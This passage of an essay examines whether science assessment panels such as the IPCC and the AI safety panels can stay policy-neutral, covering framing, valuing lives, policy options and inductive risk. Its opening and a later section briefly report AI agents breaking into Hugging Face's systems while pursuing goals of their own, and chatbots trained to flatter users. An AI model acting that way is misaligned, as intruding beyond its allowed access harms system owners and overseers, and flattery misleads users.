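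There is also a good reason to avoid the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the 2019 definition, which describes some agents badly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, they were not carrying out an objective that anyone at OpenAI had written down. The UN panel's September press release warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Salvaggio would answer that such behaviour is engineered. He writes that chatbots did not simply "develop" a habit of flattering their users; companies strengthened the habit through training on human feedback and then released the product. Both descriptions can be true. Carmakers don't intend brakes to fail, but courts hold them liable when it happens. Calling a behaviour unintended removes responsibility only if people are responsible solely for what they intend.

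Salvaggio overstates his case when he writes that the people responsible for AI's harms are "effectively absent" from the report. He treats one sentence on page 38, which traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, as a fleeting exception, but other passages also discuss the companies involved. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and private firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The members also complain that companies largely design the safety tests their own products have to pass. They name Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as firms that dominate steps in the supply chain.

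His criticism is better supported when it concerns the people further down that chain. He found no significant discussion of the workers who label data and moderate content. He also objects that copyright appears only as an obstacle to building up AI capacity, and the report does list "legal clarity on copyrighted training data" among the conditions for attracting private investment.

The panel would give up very little by adopting his remedy. "Machine systems that people design and train to perceive, learn and act" is as accurate as the current wording and shorter than most of the alternatives. Salvaggio points out that the IPCC does not take sides on policy by repeating, year after year, that human activity is warming the planet. That seems right, because who makes a technology is a matter of fact, and a panel can report it without taking a view on who should pay for the damage.

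### What a life is worth

After choosing its subjects and terms, a panel still has to add up different kinds of effects, and doing so caused one of the IPCC's worst rows. For the second assessment report, in 1995, the third working group reviewed the economic literature on the cost of climate change. Deaths from heat, storms and disease make up a large part of that cost. To add them to flooded land and lost harvests, economists gave deaths a money value, and the published values were far lower for poor countries than for rich ones.

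Economists get such values from what people will pay for safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 10,000 people in a rich country would pay 500 dollars to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay 5 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death, so economists put the value of a "statistical life" at 5 million dollars. People with a tenth of the income might pay 50 dollars each for the same safety, which gives a value of 500,000 dollars. The value is lower because they have less money to spend, not because anyone has asserted that poor people matter less.

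The unequal values become a problem when someone adds the two countries' losses together. If warming kills 1,000 people in the rich country and 10,000 in the poor one, the unequal values give a loss of 5 billion dollars in each, or 10 billion in total. Using the rich country's value for everyone raises the total to 55 billion. A programme that would prevent all these deaths for 20 billion dollars costs more than the first total but less than the second, though both totals use the same forecast of deaths.

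Economists defended the lower values for poor countries by arguing that a poor government that valued its citizens' safety at a rich country's rate would overspend on rare dangers and have less left for clean water. That is a fair argument about how a country should spend its own money, but it doesn't work well for climate change, where much of the harm to poor countries comes from rich countries' emissions. The amount that people in poor countries could pay to prevent that harm is a bad measure of the damage.

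The mathematics has no neutral setting either. A general formula for the loss is

L = Σ wᵢ × Vᵢ × Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the number of deaths in country *i*, Vᵢ the value of a statistical life there, and wᵢ the weight that the analyst gives to a dollar in that country. Plain addition sets every weight at 1, which treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. A dollar plausibly does more good for someone who has few of them. If its worth falls in proportion to income, the poor country's weight is 10, and 10 times 500,000 dollars is 5 million. The two lives then count equally. Leaving the weights out looks like the absence of a value judgement, but it is one of the options.

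The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, led the protests, and developing countries took them up when governments met to approve the summary. The chapter's authors stood by their text. In the summary, governments said there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. They also noted that almost all the studies had valued lives in developing countries below those in developed ones, and warned against letting money values obscure the human consequences.

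This was a decent outcome, because the summary revealed a choice that most readers of a damage estimate would never have noticed, and did so without recommending a policy. But the chapter's figures still rested on the unequal values, and the warning didn't show how the total would change under other values. Publishing the alternative totals side by side would have served ministers better, much as a panel can tell them the level of harm above which a licensing rule's benefits exceed its costs.

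AI panels have mostly avoided putting a monetary value on lives, but they still have to choose how to average performance. According to the UN panel's July report, the best models answer about 95 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of doctoral-level science, yet machine translation involving Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". If a panel averaged performance across users, errors in Tigrinya would hardly move the score. If it gave each of the world's 7,000 or so languages equal weight, AI would look like a failure. The first measure suggests that governments should get the technology into clinics quickly, and the second that most of them should wait.

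### The argument from framing

These cases all support one argument against neutral assessment:

1. Any choice of scope, terms and measures favours some policies over others.
2. Evidence cannot make that choice, so whoever makes it must rely on values.
3. Therefore no assessment is neutral with respect to policy.

The argument is a good one, but "favours" can mean strengthening the case for acting on a problem or strengthening the case for a particular remedy. A report on loss of control strengthens the case for doing something about it, but doesn't by that fact strengthen the case for licensing AI companies over suing them, or for either over more public research. The burning embers diagram makes 4°C of warming look worse than 2°C, but has no bearing on whether a tax or a cap is the better way to avoid it. Scope and terms mainly affect which problems get on the agenda. Measures can also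 affect the choice of remedy, as the values of life did, because they determine how much a remedy is worth.

Defenders of the rule can rightly reply that a bias in attention is not a recommendation, so the AI Safety Report does not prescribe policy by dropping privacy. But the bias still means that the report is not neutral. A government with money for one new team will be more likely to hire people who test frontier models after reading the 2026 edition, and more likely to fund language data after reading the UN panel's report, even though neither document recommends doing so. A report can therefore frame the issues and still keep its promise not to recommend policy. But it can keep the promise to be neutral, which the IPCC made in 1998 and the AI Safety Report's founders made in 2024, only for choices among remedies to a problem it has already picked out.

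A better defence of neutrality is that governments set the scope openly. If ministers choose the questions, the values behind the choice are theirs, and the experts only answer what they are asked. This defence works fairly well for the IPCC, since governments help to define its questions, as Oweke notes in the piece for the Council on Foreign Relations. It also works for the UN panel's military exclusion, because states negotiated it in public drafts.

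It works much less well for most of what the AI panels choose. Governments started the AI Safety Report, but Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". The UN panel has no assembly of governments to give it questions. In July its members published a list of possible thematic briefs, with the environment and child safety first. The first brief, in September, was on loss of control, which was not on the list. The members had said that the list was not complete, and a serious incident had happened in the meantime, so the choice may well have been wise, but it was their own. The independence that keeps governments from interfering with the findings also makes the experts answerable for the agenda. That could change for the UN panel, which has offered to take on tasks that member states set.

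A choice is also not fair just because governments made it. The states that argued hardest over the word "lethal" were not trying to help readers understand weapons. A scope set by governments reflects their bargaining power as well as their values, and so does the work of a panel that accepts it.

The remaining reply is that the panels can be neutral together even if no single report is. If one panel leaves out privacy and another covers it, a reader of both gets a balanced picture. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they point to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for the four concerns they dropped. That panel does discuss biased systems and discrimination, the growing demand for energy and water, and the threat that mass data collection poses to privacy, but it mentions copyright, the fourth concern, only briefly. The arrangement also depends on each panel continuing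 to cover what the other omits, and in its September brief the UN panel took up a subject that already has a section in the AI Safety Report.

Military AI shows the limit of the idea, because the UN handles it separately, through talks among governments rather than a scientific panel. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly first took up the subject at the session that began in 2024. The resulting resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers only military AI, which the UN scientific panel's mandate excludes. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants at an exchange in Geneva in June 2026 warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for human judgement. They had no report from a UN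 scientific panel assessing how strong the evidence for that is.

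## Describing policy options without recommending one

Governments want to know what they could do about the dangers a panel describes, but telling them what to do would break the rule against prescribing policy. Panels therefore rely mainly on conditional statements of the form "to reach goal G, measure M is needed". Researchers can test whether reaching G requires M.

### How a conditional statement turns into advice

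Suppose a city council asks a panel of traffic engineers for help with road deaths. The engineers write that "to halve road deaths, the city needs a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour." A councillor who cares most about journey times can accept all their evidence and still vote against the limit, because she never agreed that deaths must fall by half.

In practice she will struggle, because everyone on the council wants fewer road deaths, and when everyone shares the goal, people hear a conditional statement as an instruction. The panel isn't always to blame for that. If the limit were the only way to halve deaths, and the council wanted them halved whatever the sacrifice, the engineers would have told the truth and the council would know what to do.

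But people who share a goal usually differ in how much they would give up for it. The councillors all want fewer deaths, and they may still disagree about how much delay or money it is worth to prevent one. That disagreement becomes clear when an option is described as "half as many deaths, for 5 million a year and slower buses" rather than just "fewer deaths".

The engineers' sentence is also false, which is a worse fault. The limit would be enough to halve deaths, but it isn't necessary, because other measures would halve them too.

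| Option | Deaths a year | Cost a year | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the roads as they are | 40 | 0 | Nothing |
| 30 km/h limit everywhere | 20 | 5 million | Slower buses and cars |
| Rebuilt junctions and separate cycle lanes | 20 | 60 million | 3,000 fewer parking spaces |
| 30 km/h limit near schools, with cameras | 28 | 8 million | More surveillance, little delay |
| Limit everywhere and rebuilt junctions | 12 | 65 million | Slower traffic and less parking |

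If a panel listed only one way to reach a goal, readers would mistake a measure that is enough for one that is needed. Leaving out side effects can be just as misleading. If the table shows only deaths, the citywide limit and the rebuilt junctions look equally good. Once the council sees the costs, the limit looks like the only sensible way to halve deaths. The last column then gives bus passengers a reason to object. All three versions of the table are accurate, and each would probably lead to a different vote.

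### Scientists as map-makers

In 2015, Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions for its fifth report, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed that assessments should describe several policy options and the consequences of each. They compared scientists to map-makers, who show several routes and what lies along each but leave the traveller to decide where to go.

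Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, think that people find out what they want partly by learning what it would take. This differs from the simple division between probabilities and values, in which ministers know what they want before they open the report. They therefore propose that experts explore goals, means and consequences together. The experts would ask governments and other affected groups which goals are in dispute, work out several routes to each, and trace the good and bad side effects. Readers may then change their goals, and the experts would revise the assessment accordingly.

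The council might do this. It asked for deaths to be halved, but it might see that 12 a year is achievable and aim for that, or decide that it can't accept slower buses and settle for 28. A map can also help people who will never share the same values. A cyclist and a taxi driver might both vote for cameras near schools, for different reasons.

Havstad and Brown, the philosophers who criticised the IPCC's claim to neutrality, object that scientists still decide which routes appear. Whoever made the table left out free buses and a ban on cars in the centre. Under the map-maker model, value judgements are supposed to wait until a policymaker picks a route, but drawing each route already involves many of them. Suppose that working out a pathway takes ten judgement calls, each with two defensible answers. A map that left every call to the reader would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. No minister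 will read that many, so the scientists have to choose which ones to include, and they can't do that without some idea of what matters.

A philosophy thesis, *Climate science advice and values* (2024), makes much the same case against the model, arguing that it is complex and that each decision involves values. It suggests learning from studies of stakeholder participation. Doing so would probably widen the range of routes, but someone would also have to choose the stakeholders.

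After the UN panel published its September brief on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery with computational fixes. It also argued that the panel had sidelined a tried and tested option, holding the company liable. This criticism is slightly at odds with the panel's own description of the brief, which mentions practices from aviation and nuclear power, industries where regulators watch companies closely. But a minister who has never considered liability won't notice if a list of options leaves it out.

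Havstad and Brown's objection shows that a report on policy options can't be neutral about everything, but not that a report with five options is as bad as a report with one. Readers can compare the five, and they can complain if another is missing, as Tucker and colleagues did. The objection is strongest when most of the options depend on the same unproven thing, which is roughly what happened in the IPCC's fifth report.

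### Carbon removal in the fifth report

Climate scientists need scenarios of future emissions to study future warming. The IPCC used to write these itself. In 2006 it decided to leave the work to outside modelling groups, so that it would only assess scenarios. Beck and Mahony describe what followed in *The politics of anticipation* (2018).

For the IPCC's older scenarios, modellers started with stories about society, such as rapid industrialisation, and estimated the emissions that would follow. These scenarios included no climate policy. For the newer ones, experts first chose a few levels of radiative forcing for 2100, meaning the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. Modellers then worked out how the world could reach each level. The pathways were not meant to imply any judgement about which was desirable.

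In 2007, scientists disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should lead to 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a pathway to 2.6, so it was hard to call it representative of the research. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would itself be "policy prescriptive", because no one would then assess that future or the policies that led to it. The IPCC had promised to cover the full range of published work and agreed to consider 2.6, though even the scientists who had created the pathway doubted that it was feasible.

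A special committee then checked the pathway's assumptions and logic, and four modelling groups reproduced it. All four relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Farmers grow fuel crops, which take carbon dioxide from the air. Power stations burn the crops, capture the gas and bury it underground. Nobody had tried this at close to the necessary scale, and the committee acknowledged that the assumptions about technology and institutions would be "very challenging to achieve". It still recommended the pathway, because the pathway met its criteria for soundness and reproducibility.

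That test was weaker than it sounds. Four groups that reach the same end point with the same technology have shown that their models agree, but not that the world has enough spare farmland or that the people living on it would accept the plantations.

It isn't hard to see why the models relied so heavily on carbon removal. Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people add to the air, so a temperature limit for the end of the century comes with a budget:

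E − R ≤ B

E is everything the world emits, R is everything it removes, and B is the budget. If B is 1,000 billion tonnes (again an invented figure), the world can emit 1,000 billion tonnes without removal, or 1,400 billion if it removes 400 billion late in the century. In the second case, the temperature may pass the limit before coming back down, which modellers call overshoot.

These models also calculate the cheapest way to stay within the budget, and they discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a tonne that costs 200 dollars to remove in 60 years' time counts as about 11 dollars today (200 divided by 1.05⁶⁰), which is less than the cost of cutting a tonne now for 50 dollars. If a modeller allows large-scale removal in the future, the cheapest pathway will therefore tend to include a lot of it.

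Critics say this steered policy. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson and the political scientist Oliver Geden accused modellers of telling governments what they wanted to hear, that their targets were still within reach despite years of delay. Beck and Mahony argue that the 2.6 pathway helped make carbon removal respectable and may have pushed it ahead of deep emission cuts in political calculations. Overshoot also shifts work from the present to future generations and requires less near-term action from the countries that emit most. Europe's science academies warned that if carbon removal fell short, the damage to those generations could be irreversible.

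The claim about influence is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows what governments would have done if the IPCC had left BECCS out of its pathways. Governments had adopted the 2°C goal before the fifth report came out, so the pathway didn't create it, though it may well have sustained the goal until the Paris Agreement of 2015. BECCS has since appeared in national plans, such as the energy scenarios of Britain's National Grid.

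Defenders have a good answer to part of the charge. Dropping the 2.6 pathway because its technology was doubtful would have amounted to telling governments to give up on 2°C. Modellers also knew about the weaknesses and tried to explain them, though the warnings often didn't reach the people who used the results. But Meinshausen and Hare's argument only justifies including the 2.6 pathway, not showing a single way to achieve it. A few pathways did meet the 2°C goal with little or no carbon removal, at a considerably higher cost in the models. Saying "To stay below 2°C, the world needs carbon removal" was therefore the same mistake as saying "the city needs a speed limit". It would have been accurate to say that staying below 2°C would cost much more without carbon removal, if carbon removal worked.

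The IPCC accepted some of this. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the physical science group for the sixth report, said the fifth had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way". For its 2018 special report on 1.5°C, the panel set out to assess whether the technologies that featured heavily in the models were feasible, and what finance, institutions and changes in behaviour they would need. One of the report's four illustrative pathways used no BECCS and relied on much lower energy demand. The report is about as close as the IPCC has come to following the map-maker model.

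### Routes that governments have already taken

An assessment of future policy options should also draw on the results of policies already tried. Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, accuses the IPCC of avoiding this. When the panel published its first report in 1990, it could only study possible future policies, because Finland and Poland introduced the first carbon taxes that same year. Three decades later, Tol writes, its reports were still mostly about the future. He thinks officials tolerate criticism of their plans, which can always change, much more easily than being told that a past policy failed.

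Some of the research Tol cites reflects badly on government policies. One study found that 70 per cent of the households that bought an electric car with a subsidy would have bought one without it. Another found that a carbon tax had reduced emissions in Finland but not in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway or Sweden. Other economists found that carbon pricing had cut emissions, though he doubts that they properly accounted for factories moving abroad or weak economic growth.

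His most useful evidence compares forecasts with results. For 24 models in the IPCC's database, he worked out how far emissions would fall for each dollar of carbon tax per tonne, then compared the answers with five estimates from real carbon prices. Three of the five put the cut at about 0.12 per cent per dollar, and 21 of the 24 models predicted a larger cut than that. If the effect is proportional, a tax of 50 dollars would cut emissions by about 6 per cent, and the cut of a fifth in the invented opening example would be far too optimistic. Five studies aren't many, and the other two found larger effects, but a government choosing between a tax and a ban would want to see the comparison.

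Tol's charge is too broad. He concedes that the sixth report, published in 2021 and 2022, did use evidence on whether policies had worked, and he quotes its conclusion that most of the policies researchers had assessed, including carbon prices in Europe and British Columbia, had reduced emissions. But he finds it inexcusable that the report essentially ignored the evidence on what such cuts had cost. He is also a party to the dispute, as he admits when he writes that the IPCC has long ignored what he has to say.

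Tol also complains that research weighing the damage from climate change against the cost of preventing it belongs to neither of the IPCC working groups that cover those subjects separately. When economists tried to include such work in the second report, Switzerland objected. According to Tol, Swiss officials said in private that this kind of analysis amounts to direct policy advice, because it specifies what carbon tax governments should charge. That isn't quite right, because an "optimal" tax depends on how much weight the economist gives to future people and to deaths in poor countries. A table of taxes under several such weights would describe the options without recommending one, although a single figure with the weights in an appendix would look very much like a recommendation.

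A panel can judge past policies without breaking the rule against prescription. If it finds that a tax missed its target, readers can still disagree about whether to repeal the tax or raise it. So if the IPCC has been timid about such judgments, the rule isn't the reason. AI panels have less to fear from making them, partly because many of the promises they can check so far came from companies rather than governments. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and add that there are no standardised external audits of the companies' newer safety frameworks. The harder test will come when laws such as the European Union's AI Act have been in force long enough for panels to find shortcomings in them.

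### Five authors who wanted to prescribe

Some IPCC authors object to being limited to conditional statements. In December 2023, during the COP28 climate summit, five lead authors called for the power to prescribe policies and to oversee how governments carried them out. Salon's *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies* (2023) relayed the story from the *Guardian*. Sonia Seneviratne, an IPCC vice-chair, said that as climate change worsens, it is becoming harder to be relevant without being prescriptive. Gert-Jan Nabuurs, who had helped lead chapters in three reports, complained that authors "can't make hard statements on what should be done".

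In the example that Salon quotes, Seneviratne wants scientists to be able to tell governments which policies they will have to adopt "if you want to achieve this aim", where policymakers have chosen the aim. This is a conditional statement, because the scientist says only what the aim would require. IPCC authors could write such a sentence under the existing rule if the evidence showed that no other policies would achieve the aim.

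Her wider point still holds. The remaining carbon budget shrinks every year, and fewer routes to the goal fit within it. When only one or two remain, an accurate statement of what meeting the goal would require is nearly a recommendation for anyone who keeps the goal. A government can still give up the goal, though few would want to say so publicly. The rule therefore does less to protect a government's freedom of choice the longer the government waits.

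According to Salon, Nabuurs also said that countries were exerting more influence and the panel was becoming less independent. The power to prescribe policy wouldn't help much with that, because a government that objects to being told it needs to close coal plants to reach its target would hardly accept being told simply to close them. Overseeing implementation is a separate job, closer to an inspector's, and governments would have to create a body to do it.

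### Sorting sentences from the AI reports

Both AI panels promise to leave the choice to governments. Bengio and colleagues state in their chapter on risk-management practices that recommendations are outside its scope, and in their conclusion that the report is "not prescriptive about what should be done". It's possible to check such promises sentence by sentence, with a simple test:

1. Does the sentence urge, require or praise a course of action? If it doesn't, it is a finding.
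2. If it does, does the passage give a goal that the action would serve, and leave the reader free to reject that goal? If so, it is a conditional statement.
3. If it doesn't, it is a recommendation.

A sentence containing "must" or "should" isn't necessarily prescriptive, since both words can appear in a conditional statement. The table applies the test to sentences from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and from section 3.7, on governance, of the UN panel's July report. The last column gives the reading most favourable to the authors.

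| Sentence | Source | Result | Most charitable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to realise their full potential, risks must be effectively managed" | AI Safety Report, executive summary | Conditional statement | Almost a truism, and it names no policy |
| "Without strong international coordination, it is harder for countries to address cross-border externalities" | AI Safety Report, 3.1 | Finding | The authors give the costs of coordination straight afterwards |
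| "'defence-in-depth' may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes" | AI Safety Report, 3.3 | Conditional statement | "May" leaves room for other methods |
| Developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks" | AI Safety Report, 3.4 | Conditional statement | Advice to companies on how to avoid catastrophe, with no law attached |
| "AI capabilities are increasing faster than the ability to measure them" | UN report, 3.7 | Finding | None needed |
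| "Closing the digital divide will require new mechanisms" | UN report, 3.7 | Conditional statement | Governments had already set the goal |
| "The unit of evaluation must be the deployed system" | UN report, 3.7 | Recommendation | A technical point: tests of a model alone miss risks from its tools and users |
| "A balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum" | UN report, 3.7 | Recommendation | A definition of "balanced" |
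| A UN-based platform is "one promising option to host this dialogue" | UN report, 3.7 | Conditional statement alone, recommendation in context | One host among several, for governments that want every country included |

The open-weight sentence is the hardest case in the AI Safety Report. Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and alter, and the company that releases one can't take it back. The sentence gives the goal as "to avoid catastrophic harm", which no reader will reject, so it has the same weakness as the engineers' advice about road deaths. But Bengio and colleagues also explain why the advice may be hard to follow, and they spend much of the chapter on the benefits of open models for researchers and poorer countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles the same idea more carefully. It reports that researchers consistently call for tests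 of a model's safety before publication, and a reader can check whether researchers do advise this. Attribution can still make it easy to include a recommendation in a report, if the authors quote only the researchers they agree with.

The passage on international coordination comes closest to a good map of the policy options. According to its first paragraph, countries acting alone will find it harder to stop firms from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. According to its second, acting together limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with regulation and can mean long negotiations. A government could use the two paragraphs to argue for a treaty or against one.

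The "balanced approach" sentence does less well at describing options without recommending one. The approach combines binding law with codes of ethics, voluntary commitments and technical standards, a list long enough to include almost anything a government might try. But "balanced" is a word of praise, so the sentence implies that a country is wrong to rely on voluntary commitments alone, or to want binding law and little else. It implies this even if the members meant only to say what balance would consist of. They give no evidence that a mixture works better, and in the same section they write that existing instruments "rarely measure real-world effectiveness".

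The UN platform is harder to classify. The panel calls it only "one promising option" and ties it to a goal that a government could reject, continuous dialogue open to all countries. But the panel has already endorsed that goal in the preceding bullet point, where it calls platforms for dialogue between AI developers, states and scientists "critical" and says that more sustained processes are needed. Because it then suggests only one host, the two bullet points together recommend a UN platform. The panel mentions no drawbacks, and the omission is more noticeable because it is a UN panel.

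An earlier section of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report, on human rights and democracy, contains a more direct sentence than either of these: "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture." The members mean that governments should regulate systems built to persuade as well as the content they produce. They argue that rules aimed only at outputs will always lag behind such systems. That argument could have supported a reasonable conditional statement, but no evidence about persuasion can justify the words "most urgent", which rank one policy above all the others.

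The UN report fails this test more often than the AI Safety Report, probably in part because of its format. Section 3.7 covers its subject in a couple of pages of bullet points and a box, while the AI Safety Report has a long chapter. Writers who have one line for each point cut goals, alternatives and drawbacks first. Including them for the platform would have taken perhaps two more lines: "If governments want a permanent forum that includes every country, the UN already has the members. Summits and standards bodies include fewer countries, but they may reach agreement sooner."

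## Deciding how confident to sound

Authors who recommend no policy still have to choose how strongly to word their findings. Neither "AI agents may escape human control" nor "AI agents will probably escape human control" recommends anything, but a minister would react to them very differently. Since the 1950s, some philosophers have argued that the evidence alone can't decide the wording, because any wording may turn out to be wrong and some mistakes do more harm than others, a problem known as inductive risk.

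### How much evidence is enough

The best-known version of the argument is in Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
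5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner pointed out that people want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence, because a bad buckle hurts nobody. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

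He thought the older arguments that science involves values were too weak. One was that scientists use values when they choose what to study, but opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science begins. A panel can make the same reply about its scope when governments have set it. But no government can decide in advance how much evidence is enough for each of the thousands of sentences in a report.

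A little decision theory makes the argument more exact. Suppose a panel has to state whether a town's sea defences are adequate, and puts the probability that they are not at *p*. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F, since it does harm only if the defences are fine. Reassurance has an expected cost of *p* × M. The warning is the better choice when

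*p* > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the panel should warn when the probability of danger exceeds 50 per cent. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, it should warn above 10 per cent. Two panels could therefore study the same data, agree on a probability of 20 per cent, and honestly differ on whether to warn, because they disagree about how bad a flood is compared with wasted money.

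Fear of floods gives a panel reason to issue a warning at a lower estimate, but not to raise the estimate itself from 20 per cent to 40. Without this distinction, Rudner's argument would excuse wishful thinking. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, takes the distinction from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it.

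### Reporting the probability instead

The panel could also avoid the choice by writing "there is a 20 per cent chance that the defences are inadequate" and letting each reader apply their own threshold. Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, defended this division of labour in 1956, and the rule against prescribing policy relies on it too. It would suit the town, because the hospital on the seafront and the owner of a beach hut should have different thresholds.

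Rudner had already answered this kind of objection. He argued that reporting a probability of 20 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 20 per cent, which may also be a mistake. He was right, but this mistake usually matters much less than wrongly stating that "the defences are adequate", which misleads everyone who relies on it. If a panel writes 12 per cent when the evidence supports 15, it misleads only readers whose threshold lies between the two, meaning those who think a missed danger is about 5.7 to 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

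A bigger difficulty is that researchers make many of the important choices before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas shows this with a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and counted tumours in the livers of the females. American regulators relied heavily on the result. Pathologists re-examined the same slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and again at the request of the paper industry in 1990, and got different counts each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree how to classify what they saw, so they voted, and four votes counted as a "consensus". Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards.

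Pathologists who treat every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while those who treat them all as malignant may burden industry with rules it doesn't need. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but an expert could recognise the liver damage from the higher doses under the microscope. With 50 animals in each group, the study was also too small to settle what happens at low doses. It could not detect one extra cancer per hundred rats, and even a study with 200 rats in all cost about 3 million dollars. Finding no effect was therefore consistent with either a safe dose or a small risk.

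The pathologists could have listed the borderline growths separately and let readers count them either way. That works for one choice, but the number of versions multiplies with each further choice, as it did with the map-maker's routes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), reaches a similar conclusion about the advice itself. She agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, and repairs it by dropping the assumption that scientists must accept or reject a claim outright. She argues that advisers still have to express their results in some form, whether a probability, a category or a hedge, and that fitting their beliefs to that form is itself a decision.

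### Hedging until nobody can object

Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid these decisions by stating their uncertainty carefully enough. If they can't defend "20 per cent", they can write "between 5 and 40 per cent", and if they can't defend that, "possible". They keep weakening the claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, at which point the consequences of a mistake hardly matter. Betz gives the IPCC as an example of this practice.

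The threshold formula shows why he is partly right. When the probability of a danger is 0.9999, only someone who thinks a false alarm is at least 9,999 times as bad as a missed danger would hold back the warning. So the IPCC can write that human activity has warmed the climate without making any value judgement worth arguing about. But few of the findings ministers need are that certain. Wider ranges would make them safer to state, but a forecast that sea level will rise by between zero and five metres this century is too vague to help anyone design a harbour.

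In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2022), the philosopher Mathias Frisch objects to hedging on moral grounds. He argues that scientists who can give a judgement the public needs ought to give it, and that hedging instead is passing the buck. The standard itself also has a problem, since the stakes help to determine which doubts are reasonable. Courts demand more proof to send someone to prison than to order them to pay a debt, because wrongly imprisoning someone would be a worse mistake.

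*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies directly to Betz, arguing that his own example fails because IPCC authors still have to "translate" what they know into the claims they publish. They mostly do this with a fixed vocabulary.

### The IPCC's scale

The IPCC ties ten phrases to ranges of probability, which it calls calibrated language.

| Phrase | Probability |
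|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. They can combine the two scales. In the fifth report they wrote that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with medium confidence. A probability given without a confidence rating means that their confidence is high or very high.

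The IPCC took some time to separate confidence from probability. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the guidance for the 2001 report tied confidence to probabilities as well, so "medium confidence" meant 33 to 67 per cent. Since the fifth report, the IPCC has not attached numbers to confidence levels.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's *Climate Change Assessments* uses the example of a coin to explain what a confidence rating adds to a probability. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might put the chance of heads at one half, and so might someone who has seen it land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. Most people would rather bet on the coin they have watched, even though the probability is the same.

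The scale gives "likely" a fixed meaning, so readers no longer have to supply their own. But it also loses information, because "likely" can describe an event with a probability of 67 per cent or one with a probability of 98 per cent. The ranges also overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. This gives a cautious author good reason to choose the weaker word. If an author puts a probability at 91 per cent and the best estimate later falls to 88, "very likely" will have been an overclaim, while "likely" will still be correct.

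The loss is greatest for low-probability dangers. Suppose the town can build a sea wall for 10 units, and a severe flood would do 100 units of damage without the wall and none with it. Building an unnecessary wall wastes 10 units (F), while failing to build a needed one loses 90 more than building it would have (M). M is nine times F, so the town should build if the probability of the flood is above 0.1. The mayor can make that decision if the panel writes "20 per cent", but not if it writes "unlikely", which could mean anything from 0 to 33 per cent.

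Bradley and colleagues ask how such statements could still guide a decision. The standard theory of expected utility needs a single probability and has no place for confidence ratings. One alternative is to work out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the range, and then choose the option whose worst result is best:

V(*a*) = min EUₚ(*a*), for all *p* in the range

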